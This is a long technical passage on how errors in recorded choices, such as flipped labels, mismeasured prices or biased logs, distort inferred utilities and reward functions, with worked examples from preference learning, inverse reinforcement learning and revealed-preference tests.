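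At ε = 0.10, a utility difference of 1 shrinks by 22 per cent and a difference of 4 by 49 per cent. If all differences shrank by the same factor, only the unit of utility would change, but unequal shrinkage matters as soon as the analyst adds utilities together. Suppose that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. One good is worth 4 and three others are worth 1 each, and the records compare each of them separately with having nothing. The true utility is 4 for the single good and 3 for the bundle of the other three, so the agent would choose the single good 73 per cent of the time. The learned values are 2.05 for the single good and 3 × 0.776 = 2.33 for the bundle, so the model ranks the bundle higher and predicts that the agent will choose the single good only 43 per cent of the time.

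All the pairwise orders in the records are still correct, so checking them would not reveal the distortion. A flip rate of 5 per cent is just enough to reverse this trade-off. Records that compared the single good directly with the bundle would help, but a utility function is useful largely because it predicts choices nobody has recorded. A reward model that scores an answer by adding up separate merits could go wrong in the same way, though only tests on trained models can show by how much.

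Concentrated errors can reverse even the order of two options. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, and the analyst again learns each value from comparisons with having nothing. If the site that records choices about A flips 20 per cent of them and the site that records choices about B makes no errors, the learned values are 0.99 for A and 1.00 for B.

Suppose the clerk records one in ten lottery choices as choices of the sure outcome. An indifferent agent takes each option half the time, but the log shows the sure outcome in 55 per cent of cases. The analyst therefore infers a utility difference of 0.20 in favour of the sure outcome.

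### The pull of a single false record

When a probability model is fitted, each record pulls the learned difference Δ up or down, and the estimate settles where the pulls cancel. A record's pull is the rate at which its log likelihood changes with Δ. If the agent prefers the first option by Δ, a record that shows the first option pulls the estimate up with strength 1/(1 + e^Δ), while a record that shows the second pulls it down with strength e^Δ/(1 + e^Δ), which is e^Δ times as strong.

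At Δ = 6, a correct record pulls with a strength of 0.0025 and a flipped one with 0.9975, about 400 times as hard (e⁶ ≈ 403). The model already gives the correct choice a probability close to 1, so a record of it barely changes the estimate. A record of the wrong choice, which has a probability of about 1 in 400, is strong evidence that the difference is smaller.

When each comparison has many records and every difference can take its own value, the pulls cancel at the compressed values in the table, and the leverage does no further harm. With few records, the leverage matters a good deal. If the analyst has 20 records of a choice with a true difference of 6 and one is false, the learned difference is ln 19, or about 2.9.

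Flipped records also matter when the model is restricted so that one number has to explain many comparisons. Suppose that a driver's utility difference between two routes is a weight w times the time saved, and that w is really 1. The routes differ by one unit of time in half of the records and by six in the other half, and 10 per cent of the records in each half are flipped. Given plenty of data, the best-fitting weight is about 0.39, whereas the one-unit comparisons alone would give 0.78. Most of this distortion comes from flipped records of the six-unit choices, where the faster route was more obviously better.

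In a restricted model, a record's effect on a feature's weight also grows with the recorded difference in that feature. If a typist enters a price of 10 as 1,000 and the agent bought the item, the agent appears not to mind a very high price. One such entry can affect the weight more than many correct entries combined.

### Errors in the recorded situation

Smaller errors in prices, times or odds do their damage more gradually. Suppose that an agent rates options and that the ratings fall in a straight line as the price rises. The analyst has the right ratings, but the recorded prices contain random errors that average zero and have nothing to do with the true price or the rating. Some of the variation in the recorded prices is then noise, to which the agent never responded. The analyst averages the response over all the variation and gets a slope that is too shallow. Statisticians call this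 attenuation. The slope shrinks by the factor

variance of true price / (variance of true price + variance of error).

If the error variance is a quarter of the true variance, the factor is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the agent seems to care 20 per cent less about price than it does. The standard deviation of these errors is half that of the true prices, which is not extreme. With enough data, the formula is exact for a straight line with one feature. In a Bradley–Terry model the weight usually shrinks too, but the factor also depends on how the errors are distributed.

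A constant error, such as a thermometer reading two degrees high, does not distort the estimated slope. It only leads the analyst to infer that the agent turns on the heating at a temperature two degrees higher than it actually does.

With several features, some of the effect lost from a badly recorded feature moves to others that are correlated with it. Suppose a driver cares only about travel time, not distance, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 across the recorded routes. We measure both in standard deviations and set the true weight of time at 1. If the distances are correct and the recorded times have the same error as before, a linear fit gives time a weight of 0.59 and distance a weight of 0.33. The driver appears to dislike distance because it helps predict the true time when the recorded time is unreliable.

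The model would still predict the driver's choices fairly well on roads like those in the data. It would fail on a new motorway that saves one unit of time but adds two units of distance. The driver gains 1 unit of utility by taking it, but the model predicts a small loss, 0.59 − 2 × 0.33 = −0.07.

A record can also list the wrong options. If a shop's log shows the full catalogue when the customer's favourite product had sold out, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the customer rejected it, even though the log records the customer's choice correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues which found that wrong assumptions about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

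### Methods that settle on the wrong answer

Some methods designed to tolerate noise still fail. In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) examined two of them, from Keshavarz and colleagues (2011) and Bertsimas and colleagues (2015). Both infer an agent's preferences from decisions that can take any value in a range, such as a quantity or a temperature. Because noisy records can conflict, both methods allow each decision to fall short of the best and look for the preferences that minimize the total shortfall.

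Aswani and colleagues prove that neither method is consistent, meaning that its estimates need not approach the true values as the data grow. The problem is that both methods measure error by the shortfall, which is how much worse the recorded decision would have been for the agent, while noise changes the recorded decision itself. Their alternative is to choose the preferences whose predicted decisions are closest to the recorded ones.

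In their simplest experiment, an agent picks a number y between −1 and 1 to minimize (θ + u)·y. The signal u is known and varies from case to case, while θ is the preference the methods have to learn, with a true value of 1. Random noise with a variance of 1 disturbed each recorded decision. The table gives the average error in θ over 100 repetitions.

| Number of records | Keshavarz and colleagues | Bertsimas and colleagues | Aswani and colleagues |
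|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.869 | 0.555 | 0.262 |
| 100 | 0.826 | 0.489 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.817 | 0.478 | 0.001 |

A hundred times as much data barely helped the two older methods. The size of θ + u determines the agent's shortfall from a wrong decision, so a smaller θ makes the shortfall look smaller in many of the disturbed records. The older methods can therefore reduce the total shortfall by underestimating how much the agent cares, an error that somewhat resembles the compression of utility differences.

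The harm varies with the problem. It was greatest here because the best decision always lay at the edge of the permitted range. In a second experiment, more of the best decisions lay inside the range. The error of Keshavarz and colleagues' method fell to 0.024 with 1,000 records, while the error of Bertsimas and colleagues' method was still about 0.30.

Aswani and colleagues also used real data from a thermostat in a university building in Berkeley. They modelled each setting as a compromise between comfort and saving energy, and tested the learned preferences on 14,500 held-back records. With 1,000 training records, their method had a mean squared prediction error of 1.31, compared with about 2.2 for each of the other two methods. With only ten, its error was 1.37, still lower than the others' error with 1,000. Nobody knows the occupants' true preferences, so this comparison only measures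 how well the methods predict. The noise also includes people's own lapses and the model's crudeness, as well as any recording errors.

The guarantee for their method requires a correct model of the agent and noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the situation. A sensor with random errors around the true value meets the noise conditions, but one that reads high on hot days does not.

### Small errors and large ones in inverse reinforcement learning

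In inverse reinforcement learning, slightly wrong records can produce a utility function that is more than slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate show that this can happen when the behavioural model, the analyst's assumption about how an agent's behaviour follows from its reward function, is slightly wrong. An analyst who ignores recording errors has such a model, because the recorded behaviour no longer follows from the reward in the way the analyst assumes.

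The distance between two reward functions here measures how differently they rank policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two almost unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart.

In the standard probability models, a small change in the reward produces a small change in the policy. Skalse and Abate prove that under any such model, two reward functions can be almost exact opposites and still produce arbitrarily similar policies. The simplest case is an agent that is nearly indifferent between two options. With a utility difference of 0.02, it chooses the first option 50.5 per cent of the time, and with a difference of −0.02, 49.5 per cent. A recording error that shifts the observed share by little more than one percentage point can therefore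 reverse the inferred preference. Excluding nearly indifferent agents doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem still holds if all the reward functions considered have the same overall size.

An error in the assumed discount rate γ, the factor by which an agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait, can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.90 can go to its destination directly or through a halfway point. Take any reward function, add 90 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtract 100 from the reward for the next step. The agent values the second change at 0.90 × 100 = 90, so the two cancel and its behaviour stays the same. Even with a perfectly accurate record of its actions, an analyst can't tell the two reward functions apart. At γ = 0.91, however, the changes make the indirect route worth 1 less, and changes ten times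 as large would make it worth 10 less. If the analyst wrongly assumes 0.91, the two functions can rank the routes differently, and whichever one the analyst infers may be far from the truth. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in γ, however small, the analyst can't guarantee an inferred reward within any distance below 0.5 of the true one.

The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities, which describe where each action leads. This result is the most relevant to faulty records, because analysts often estimate these probabilities from logged positions. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes the agent straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the agent behaves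 the same way under either. But if the analyst wrongly concludes from the logs that every step goes straight, the expected reward for moving right becomes 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

In the running example, the scale factor σ measures how sharply the agent discriminates between options. The analyst can be wrong about σ by any amount and the inferred reward will still rank all policies correctly, because a wrong σ stretches or shrinks all reward differences by the same factor. Flipped records compress large differences more than small ones, so they can't be treated as a lower σ.

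These theorems describe the worst case. According to Skalse and Abate, a model fails their test if it badly confuses even one pair of reward functions, even if it works well for most others. An analyst who knows that the true reward depends on only a few features may be able to rule out such pairs, as long as this restriction doesn't also exclude the true reward. The evidence on more ordinary cases is more encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that although wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, the errors shrink as the model improves.

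## Telling a recording error from the agent's mistake or a change of mind

A record that conflicts with the others may be false, or it may accurately record a mistake or a changed preference. Each cause has a different remedy. Suppose the analyst in the running example again has a fifth record, showing the sure outcome at p = 0.9, but does not know why it conflicts with the other four.

If the fifth record contains a recording error, it gives no information about the agent. The analyst should correct or discard it, and the estimate stays at 0.6. If the agent made a choice error, the record is accurate and helps to predict the agent, which may make the same kind of error again. But the record is misleading about what the agent values, so the estimate should also stay at 0.6. If the agent has changed its mind, only the fifth record is current, and the new estimate is 0.95, the midpoint between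 0.9 and 1.

Suppose a program then has to choose for the agent between the middle outcome and a lottery with p = 0.8. It should choose the lottery if x = 0.6 and the middle outcome if x = 0.95. If the analyst wrongly diagnoses a change of mind, the program chooses the middle outcome and the agent loses 0.2 in expected utility. If x has really changed to 0.95 and the analyst misses it, the program chooses the lottery and the agent loses 0.15.

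How to treat an agent's mistakes also depends on the purpose of the estimate. A shop that forecasts its sales needs to predict customers' mistakes as well as their considered choices, but not the errors made in recording them. A program that shops for a customer should repeat neither the customer's mistakes nor the recording errors.

### Drift, shift and noise

The order of the records gives some evidence of whether the agent's utilities have changed. Hansen and colleagues distinguish three patterns. In drift, the utilities change slowly, so the agent's choices change a few at a time. In what they call fluctuation, the utilities jump, and many choices change at once and stay changed. In noise, a single record departs from the earlier pattern and the next ones return to it, so the utilities may appear to have changed when they have not. In their example of noise, interference makes a humidity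 sensor give a low reading, so the record misstates the situation but not the choice.

After a drift or a lasting shift, the oldest records are the most likely to be out of date. With noise, the newest record is probably the faulty one, since the others were consistent before it was added. Hansen and colleagues base their rules for deleting records on this difference.

The first record after a lasting change of mind looks the same as a one-off error, so the analyst needs later records to tell them apart. Suppose that one record in 100 is flipped, that the agent has a one in 1,000 chance of changing its mind before any given record, and that it otherwise always makes the same choice. After one contrary record, a recording error is about ten times as likely as a change of mind. If the next record is also contrary, a change of mind is about ten times as likely as two recording errors in a row,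 which have a probability of one in 10,000.

Hansen and colleagues suggest a cruder version of this reasoning. An analyst who knows how often noise occurs could attribute conflicts to new records as long as they are no more frequent than expected, and to old records once they become more frequent. But Hansen and colleagues note that this rate is not always known, and in their own work they avoid the problem by assuming that data with noise contain no other kind of change. Their methods also fill in choices nobody observed, and a wrong guess can cause a conflict. An empty feasible region looks the same whatever the cause, and they had no way to tell these cases apart.

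The odds above also depend on recording errors being independent, but these errors often cluster. An app update that swaps two buttons produces a sudden, lasting shift in the records. A thermometer that slowly loses its calibration produces drift. Comparing agents helps identify such errors. If hundreds of customers seem to reverse a preference on the night of a software update, the update is a more likely cause than a simultaneous change of mind, unless something else happened that night, such as a price rise that wasn't logged.

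Timing is less helpful for separating a recording error from a choice error, because a single deviation followed by a return to the earlier pattern could result from one slip by either the clerk or the agent.

### A slip during docking

The consequences of an action can sometimes show whether the agent or the recorder made a mistake. Stuart Armstrong, who studied how to infer human preferences at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the example of a pilot docking a spacecraft. The model comes from *Goal completion*, where the craft moves along a line of squares and the pilot can change its speed by a whole number each turn. To dock, the craft must reach the space station at zero speed. In Armstrong's example, the thrusters fall short 5 per cent of the time, so an intended change of 1 does nothing. A careful pilot would therefore start braking early, but the pilot in the example accelerates.

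Armstrong offers three explanations. The pilot may not want to dock. The pilot may be overconfident and following a plan that would work if the thrusters never fell short. Or the pilot may have accelerated by mistake. The pilot's next actions help to distinguish these explanations. An overconfident pilot sticks to the plan and then adjusts desperately near the station, while one who accelerated by mistake tries to undo it on the next turn. Armstrong warns that these distinctions are not sharp, especially on a single flight, since a pilot might enjoy odd manoeuvres.

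Armstrong assumes that the observer sees the flight correctly. If the observer has only a log, a fourth explanation is that the pilot braked and the log is wrong. The simplified model in *goal completion algorithm ideas* contains the rule needed to test this: the new speed is the old speed plus the acceleration. Suppose the craft is moving at 5 squares a turn, the right action is −1 and the log shows +1.

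| What happened | Recorded action | Next recorded speed | What the pilot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot doesn't want to dock | +1 | 6 | Makes no attempt to stop |
| The pilot is overconfident | +1 | 6 | Keeps to the plan, then adjusts near the station |
| The pilot slipped | +1 | 6 | Brakes to undo the action |
| The pilot braked and the log is wrong | +1 | 4 | Goes on braking as planned |

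Unlike a mis-recorded action, a real slip changes the craft's next speed. If the thrusters fell short on that turn, the speed would still be 5, which is equally consistent with a slip and a wrong log. But such a failure cannot turn an acceleration into a speed of 4. The speed reading could also be wrong, so the analyst should check it against the position log, which should show the craft advancing four squares on the following turn if its speed was 4.

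This test works only if the log includes a separate measurement of speed. Some systems calculate speed from the recorded actions, so a wrongly recorded action produces a wrong speed that matches it. The test also requires the choice to have a physical effect. A purchase changes the stock on the shelf and the balance in an account, so a shop can run a similar check. An annotator's click on the better of two answers changes only the record, so the test can't be used there.

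### What the frequency of contrary choices can reveal

Without physical traces, the analyst has to rely on how often the agent appears to choose the option it values less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agent really makes such a contrary choice with probability 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the better option's utility minus the other's. In one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from this kind of model, and 33.6 per cent of them differed from the labels a noiseless chooser would have given. The same share would result if every pair had a utility difference of about 0.68. None of these contrary labels came from a recording error, so a large number of contrary records is weak evidence of faulty recording.

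How their frequency changes with Δ is more informative. The agent's own contrary choices vanish as Δ grows, but uniform flips remain, because a clerk who presses the wrong key at random does so just as often when the agent's choice was easy. With a flip rate of ε, the share of contrary records is ε + (1 − 2ε)/(1 + e^Δ), which levels off at ε. The table uses ε = 0.05.

| Utility difference Δ | Contrary records without flips | Contrary records with flips | Share of those that are flips |
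|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 13% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 74% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 99% |

Most contrary records are accurate at Δ = 1, but nearly all are false at Δ = 6. Deleting every contrary record at Δ = 1 would discard about seven true records for every false one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which compares methods for discounting flipped labels, therefore concludes that no method can undo flips on close choices.

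Flips level off in this way only if they are equally likely at every Δ. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests its method against uniform flips and against flips that are more likely when the two items are close in strength, and treats the second kind as more realistic for annotators. Recording errors can also follow the second pattern, for example if an interviewer has to interpret hesitant answers. They then become rarer as Δ grows, just as the agent's own contrary choices do, and the analyst will probably conclude that the agent discriminates less sharply than it does.

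Even a clear floor of 5 per cent doesn't show that the recorder is at fault. Suppose the recorder is perfect, but the agent's attention lapses in 5 per cent of its choices, however easy they are, and it then takes the option it would otherwise have rejected. The formula is the same, with the lapse rate in place of ε, so every pattern of records has the same probability under either explanation. If the agent lapses at rate δ and the recorder flips at rate ε, a record comes out reversed when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability

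ε(1 − δ) + δ(1 − ε) = ε + δ − 2εδ.

An analyst can estimate this combined rate from the choice data, but not how much of it comes from the recorder and how much from the agent. A floor of 4.9 per cent could come from a recorder that errs 2 per cent of the time and an agent that errs 3 per cent of the time, or the reverse. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) fits a single rate to experts' choices that covers both lapses of attention and reversed labels. That is enough for inferring utilities, since both kinds of error distort them equally. Predicting the agent's behaviour also requires the agent's own error rate, which can only be separated out with outside evidence, such as two independent recordings of the same choice.

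### A utility function and its opposite

The frequencies also fail to show which way round the preferences are. As before, a record shows the first option with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)s, where s is the probability that an agent with utility function u chooses it. Now reverse the sign of every utility and replace the flip rate ε by 1 − ε. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an agent with the opposite utilities chooses the first option with probability 1 − s, so the record shows the first option with probability

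(1 − ε) + (1 − 2(1 − ε))(1 − s)
= (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)(1 − s)
= ε + (1 − 2ε)s.

The two probabilities are identical for every pair of options. A careful recorder of an agent with utility u produces the same data as a recorder that nearly always reverses the choices of an agent with utility −u, and more records of the same kind will not distinguish the two cases. At ε = 0.5, each record is equally likely to show either option, so the data contain no information about the utilities. Okabe and colleagues therefore restrict their flip rate to values below one half.

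This restriction is usually a safe assumption, but it fails when a program swaps two columns or reverses a sign, as in the GPT-2 run. The running example avoids the problem because the analyst has set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, which requires knowing which of the two the agent prefers. Knowing one preference from outside the records is enough to determine the direction of all the others.

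A few test records can also distinguish a low flip rate from a high one. Suppose the flip rate is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the analyst adds a choice that the agent is known to have made. If that choice is recorded correctly, the record favours the lower rate by 9 to 1. Three correct records favour it by 729 to 1. The analyst should test each file or site separately, since one may be reversed while the others are sound.

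Comparing records from several sources can show which sources disagree, but not which are right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on comparisons from several experts and gives each expert a trust value, which multiplies the difference in utility between the two options compared. The method accepts an expert's comparisons if the trust value is positive, largely ignores them if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. Changing the sign of every trust value and of the whole reward function leaves the products unchanged, so the model fits the comparisons equally well either way.

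To find the right direction, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable experts outnumber those who consistently give reversed answers. All experts have equal weight at the start of training, so the larger group determines the direction the reward model learns. In simulations with a reliable majority, the method found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time. By the same mechanism, a reversed majority would lead it to the opposite reward function.

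### Why bias is harder than noise

The errors discussed so far have mostly been random. A bias is much easier to mistake for a preference because it pushes an agent's choices in a consistent direction. Okabe and colleagues faced this problem when they asked researchers to compare diagrams of electron energies in crystals. The team was studying flat bands, a feature associated with unusual magnetism and superconductivity, and already had a numerical score for flatness. The researchers' votes disagreed with the score 21 per cent of the time. The estimated rate of reversed labels was only about 5 per cent, too low to explain the disagreement.

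Okabe and colleagues also had ten experts judge the same 200 pairs. If two experts each independently departed from the score on 20 per cent of the pairs, they would disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. The observed disagreement was lower than independent errors would produce for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts. This count isn't conclusive, because some comparisons may be hard for everyone, but Okabe and colleagues report that the gap is still large enough to suggest a shared criterion after they allow for difficulty. They interpret this criterion as expert judgement that the score fails to capture. That is plausible, but a bias common to all the experts, or a display fault that affected them all in the same way, could also make them agree.

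Armstrong argues that bias is a far more serious obstacle than noise, and illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to affect what people will pay. Suppose someone values a keyboard at $25 and states a price with random noise that has a standard deviation of $5. If the person first hears a number s, such as the last two digits of their social security number, the stated price becomes

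¾ × $25 + ¼ × s, plus the noise.

The numbers average about 50, so the stated prices average $31.25. Noise alone cannot explain this, because after 100 answers the average would be more than 12 standard errors above $25. But two other explanations fit perfectly. Either the keyboard is worth $25 to this person, who is prone to anchoring, or the person has no bias and the keyboard is worth more to them after they hear a high number. They are about equally complicated and predict the same answers however long the experiment continues.

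Random noise can be described by one number and tends to average out. A bias takes as much detail to describe as a preference does, so a model can attribute the same pattern of choices to either one without losing accuracy. Recording errors concentrated in one kind of choice cause the same difficulty. If a clerk records some lottery choices as sure ones, the records also fit an agent who values certainty, or one who irrationally fears gambling.

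Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. Whatever a program then does on the agent's behalf, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

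Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual solution to such problems, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the simplest explanations include an agent that wants nothing and just happens to behave as it does, an agent that wants to perform exactly the actions it performs, and an agent that wants to avoid exactly those actions and always picks the worst action available.

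Preferring simpler explanations can't even rule out the negative of the true reward function. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, and its description is longer by only two minus signs. The flip-rate result has the same structure, except that the reversals come from the recorder rather than from an agent that has the opposite values and always acts against them.

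Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than these degenerate ones. This part of their argument is weaker because it relies on qualitative support, such as the amount of detail needed to specify how strongly anchoring affects a given person and product. The results also depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, since in a contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest.

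Armstrong and Mindermann do not regard the problem as hopeless. People routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One is enough in the keyboard example. If the analyst assumes that nobody's enjoyment of a keyboard depends on their social security number, only the $25 explanation remains. But the choice data can't confirm such an assumption, and a wrong one can lead to confident mistakes.

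Recording errors are easier to deal with in one respect, because an analyst can in principle check a record without assuming anything about the person's values. For example, a camera could have captured whether the person pressed the left or the right button.

### Modelling the agent's mistakes

One way to use assumptions about people is to build their likely mistakes into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Its example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise may predict this person's behaviour well and still infer that they value smoking.

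Hyperbolic discounting represents an inconsistent agent by dividing the value of a reward d days away by, for example, 1 + d. Such an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55 to it now. It also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is 3.44 and 100/31 is 3.23. On day 30, however, it switches to the $100. An analyst could easily mistake this reversal for a changed preference or a recording error, although the agent has followed one rule throughout.

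Evans and colleagues test the idea in a small simulated town. One agent sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe. The program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise, given the route. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the program also considers the possibility that the agent wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, make a related point about people who give feedback to robots. An analyst who assumes that these people correctly understand how the robot works can get their preferences wrong.

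In one case, the agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model that assumes the agent is consistent infers that it prefers donuts. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because it reached the cafe by a detour that makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also inferred a preference for the cafe.

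This is modest support. The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so the human judges may have been evenly divided. Their agreement with the program shows only that its inferences resemble human ones, since the agent was fictional and had no true preference to recover. Evans and colleagues list better standards than human judgement and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

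Their program also assumes an accurate record of the route. Suppose the agent went to the cafe on all three trips, but a satellite receiver placed it at the donut shop next door on two of them. The program would have to attribute the recorded donut shop visits to temptation, a false belief or noise. A model that allows more kinds of human mistake can more easily misattribute a recording error to the agent. An analyst can add a flip rate to the model as an unknown, but either recording errors or the agent's own mistakes could then explain the same contrary records. The analyst therefore needs to measure the flip rate separately, especially when the model allows many kinds of mistake.

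## Finding the wrong records

An analyst who suspects errors can compare the records with outside evidence, with one another, or with the predictions of a fitted model. Outside evidence is the strongest, because it requires no assumption about what the agent prefers. A conflict between records is weaker evidence of an error, since the agent may really have been inconsistent. A model's predictions are weaker still, because the model was fitted to the same faulty records.

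### Evidence from outside the records

A checksum is the easiest outside evidence to get. If a program calculates one when it stores a record and again when the analyst reads it, a mismatch proves that something changed in between. A checksum can't detect errors made before it was first calculated, such as the interface storing the wrong option or a program swapping two columns.

To find errors made before storage, someone has to compare the records with the original event. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2018) describes such an audit by Einav and colleagues. Households in Nielsen's Homescan panel report the quantities and prices of what they buy, and the auditors compared some reports from 2004 with a retailer's own data. About 90 per cent of the quantities matched exactly, but only 50 per cent of the prices did. The average error in the logarithm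 of price was too small to distinguish from zero, but some recorded prices for discounted purchases were far too high, apparently because Nielsen had filled in the retailer's price without subtracting the discount. An analyst would see shoppers paying full price for things they had bought because they were cheap, and would underestimate how much they care about price.

An audit also estimates the error rate if the auditor picks records at random. If 20 of 400 records are wrong, the true rate is probably between 3 and 8 per cent. If errors may cluster by site or device, each site or device needs its own sample.

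Analysts often can't go back to the original event, but they can still plant items with known answers. Kurtz-David and colleagues did this to test an interface on which people divide a budget between two goods by clicking on a line. They asked participants to click on a marked target, so any gap between the target and the recorded position was an error. Aguiar and Kashaev reanalysed the results for 23 people and 27 targets and found almost no sign that the average error differed from zero.

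A missed target could be the participant's slip or a fault in the interface. To test the recorder alone, a program can make the planted choices, for example by sending 200 clicks to the interface in a known order. Planted items measure the error rate but don't show which ordinary records are wrong, and the analyst needs many of them. If 5 per cent of records are flipped, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 planted items will reveal no errors, and it takes 59 items to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

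Recording every choice twice gives evidence about the ordinary records too. Suppose two recorders each have a flip rate of ε and make independent errors. Their records of a choice between two options disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability

d = 2ε(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.05, d is 0.095. The analyst observes d and can solve for ε:

ε = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

With d = 0.095, the square root is 0.9 and ε is 0.05. The equation has another solution, 0.95, which describes recorders that nearly always reverse the choice, so the analyst again needs outside knowledge to exclude it. Every pair that disagrees contains an error. Only about 0.3 per cent of the pairs that agree are wrong, because that requires both recorders to err on the same choice.

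Both records describe the same choice, so the agent's lapses don't affect the calculation. They would if the agent were asked the same question twice, because the second answer might differ.

Two recorders are not enough if they differ in quality. A disagreement rate of 9.5 per cent could also come from one perfect recorder and one that errs 9.5 per cent of the time. With three recorders, the analyst can solve for each error rate. Writing d₁₂ for the rate at which recorders 1 and 2 disagree, and so on,

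1 − 2ε₁ = √((1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)).

If the three disagreement rates are 6.8, 11.6 and 14 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.96, so recorder 1 errs 2 per cent of the time.

The analyst can also accept whichever option most of the records show. If all three recorders have a flip rate ε of 5 per cent, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or about 0.7 per cent.

These calculations fail if the recorders share a fault. Suppose an interface stores the wrong option 3 per cent of the time and sends the result to three logs, each of which adds independent errors at a rate of 2 per cent. Any two logs disagree 3.9 per cent of the time, so the analyst infers a flip rate of 2 per cent. The true rate in each log is 4.9 per cent, and the majority of the three is wrong 3.1 per cent of the time. Adding more logs cannot bring this below 3 per cent. The second recording should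 therefore capture the choice as directly as possible, for example with a camera pointed at the buttons, which could reveal the interface's fault. A backup of the log would only repeat the fault.

### Records that contradict each other

Without outside evidence, the analyst can check whether the records are consistent with one another. For purchases, the standard check is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A purchase reveals that the shopper likes the chosen bundle at least as much as any other affordable one, and strictly more than any that would have cost less. The purchases violate GARP if these revealed preferences form a cycle with at least one strict preference. Afriat's inequalities have a solution exactly when there is no such cycle.

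Suppose a shopper buys one drink a day and spends $3 each time.

| Day | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $2 | $4 | Tea |
| 2 | $4 | $3 | $2 | Coffee |
| 3 | $2 | $4 | $3 | Juice |

On day 1 the shopper bought tea although coffee was cheaper, which reveals a preference for tea over coffee. We can't infer anything about juice from this purchase, because juice cost too much. Day 2 reveals a preference for coffee over juice, and day 3 a preference for juice over tea. No two days contradict each other, but the three preferences form a cycle, so no utility function that always rises with more goods can explain all three purchases.

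The cycle doesn't show which record is wrong. If coffee really cost $4 on day 1, buying tea that day doesn't show that the shopper preferred it to coffee, and the cycle disappears. A wrong price for juice on day 2 or for tea on day 3 would explain the cycle equally well. The records could also all be right if the shopper likes variety.

The size of a violation is another clue. Grześkiewicz mentions Afriat's index, which analysts use to adjust inconsistent data. They count an alternative as affordable only if it cost no more than a share e of what the shopper spent, and lower e from 1 until the cycles disappear. In the table, e must fall to two-thirds. If coffee had cost $2.90 on day 1, e would only have to fall to about 0.97, and an error of slightly more than ten cents could explain the cycle.

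GARP also misses any error that creates no cycle. If a household's spending grows so fast that it can always afford last year's purchases but could never have afforded this year's purchases a year earlier, its records cannot contain a cycle, so GARP will find no errors even if many of the quantities are wrong.

On the other hand, small errors can make a consistent shopper fail the test. Aguiar and Kashaev showed this for a related test, which checks whether households plan ahead and discount the future at a constant rate. They simulated households that did exactly this and added errors to the recorded purchases. The standard version of the test, which assumes perfect records, wrongly rejected the model in 79.4 per cent of cases.

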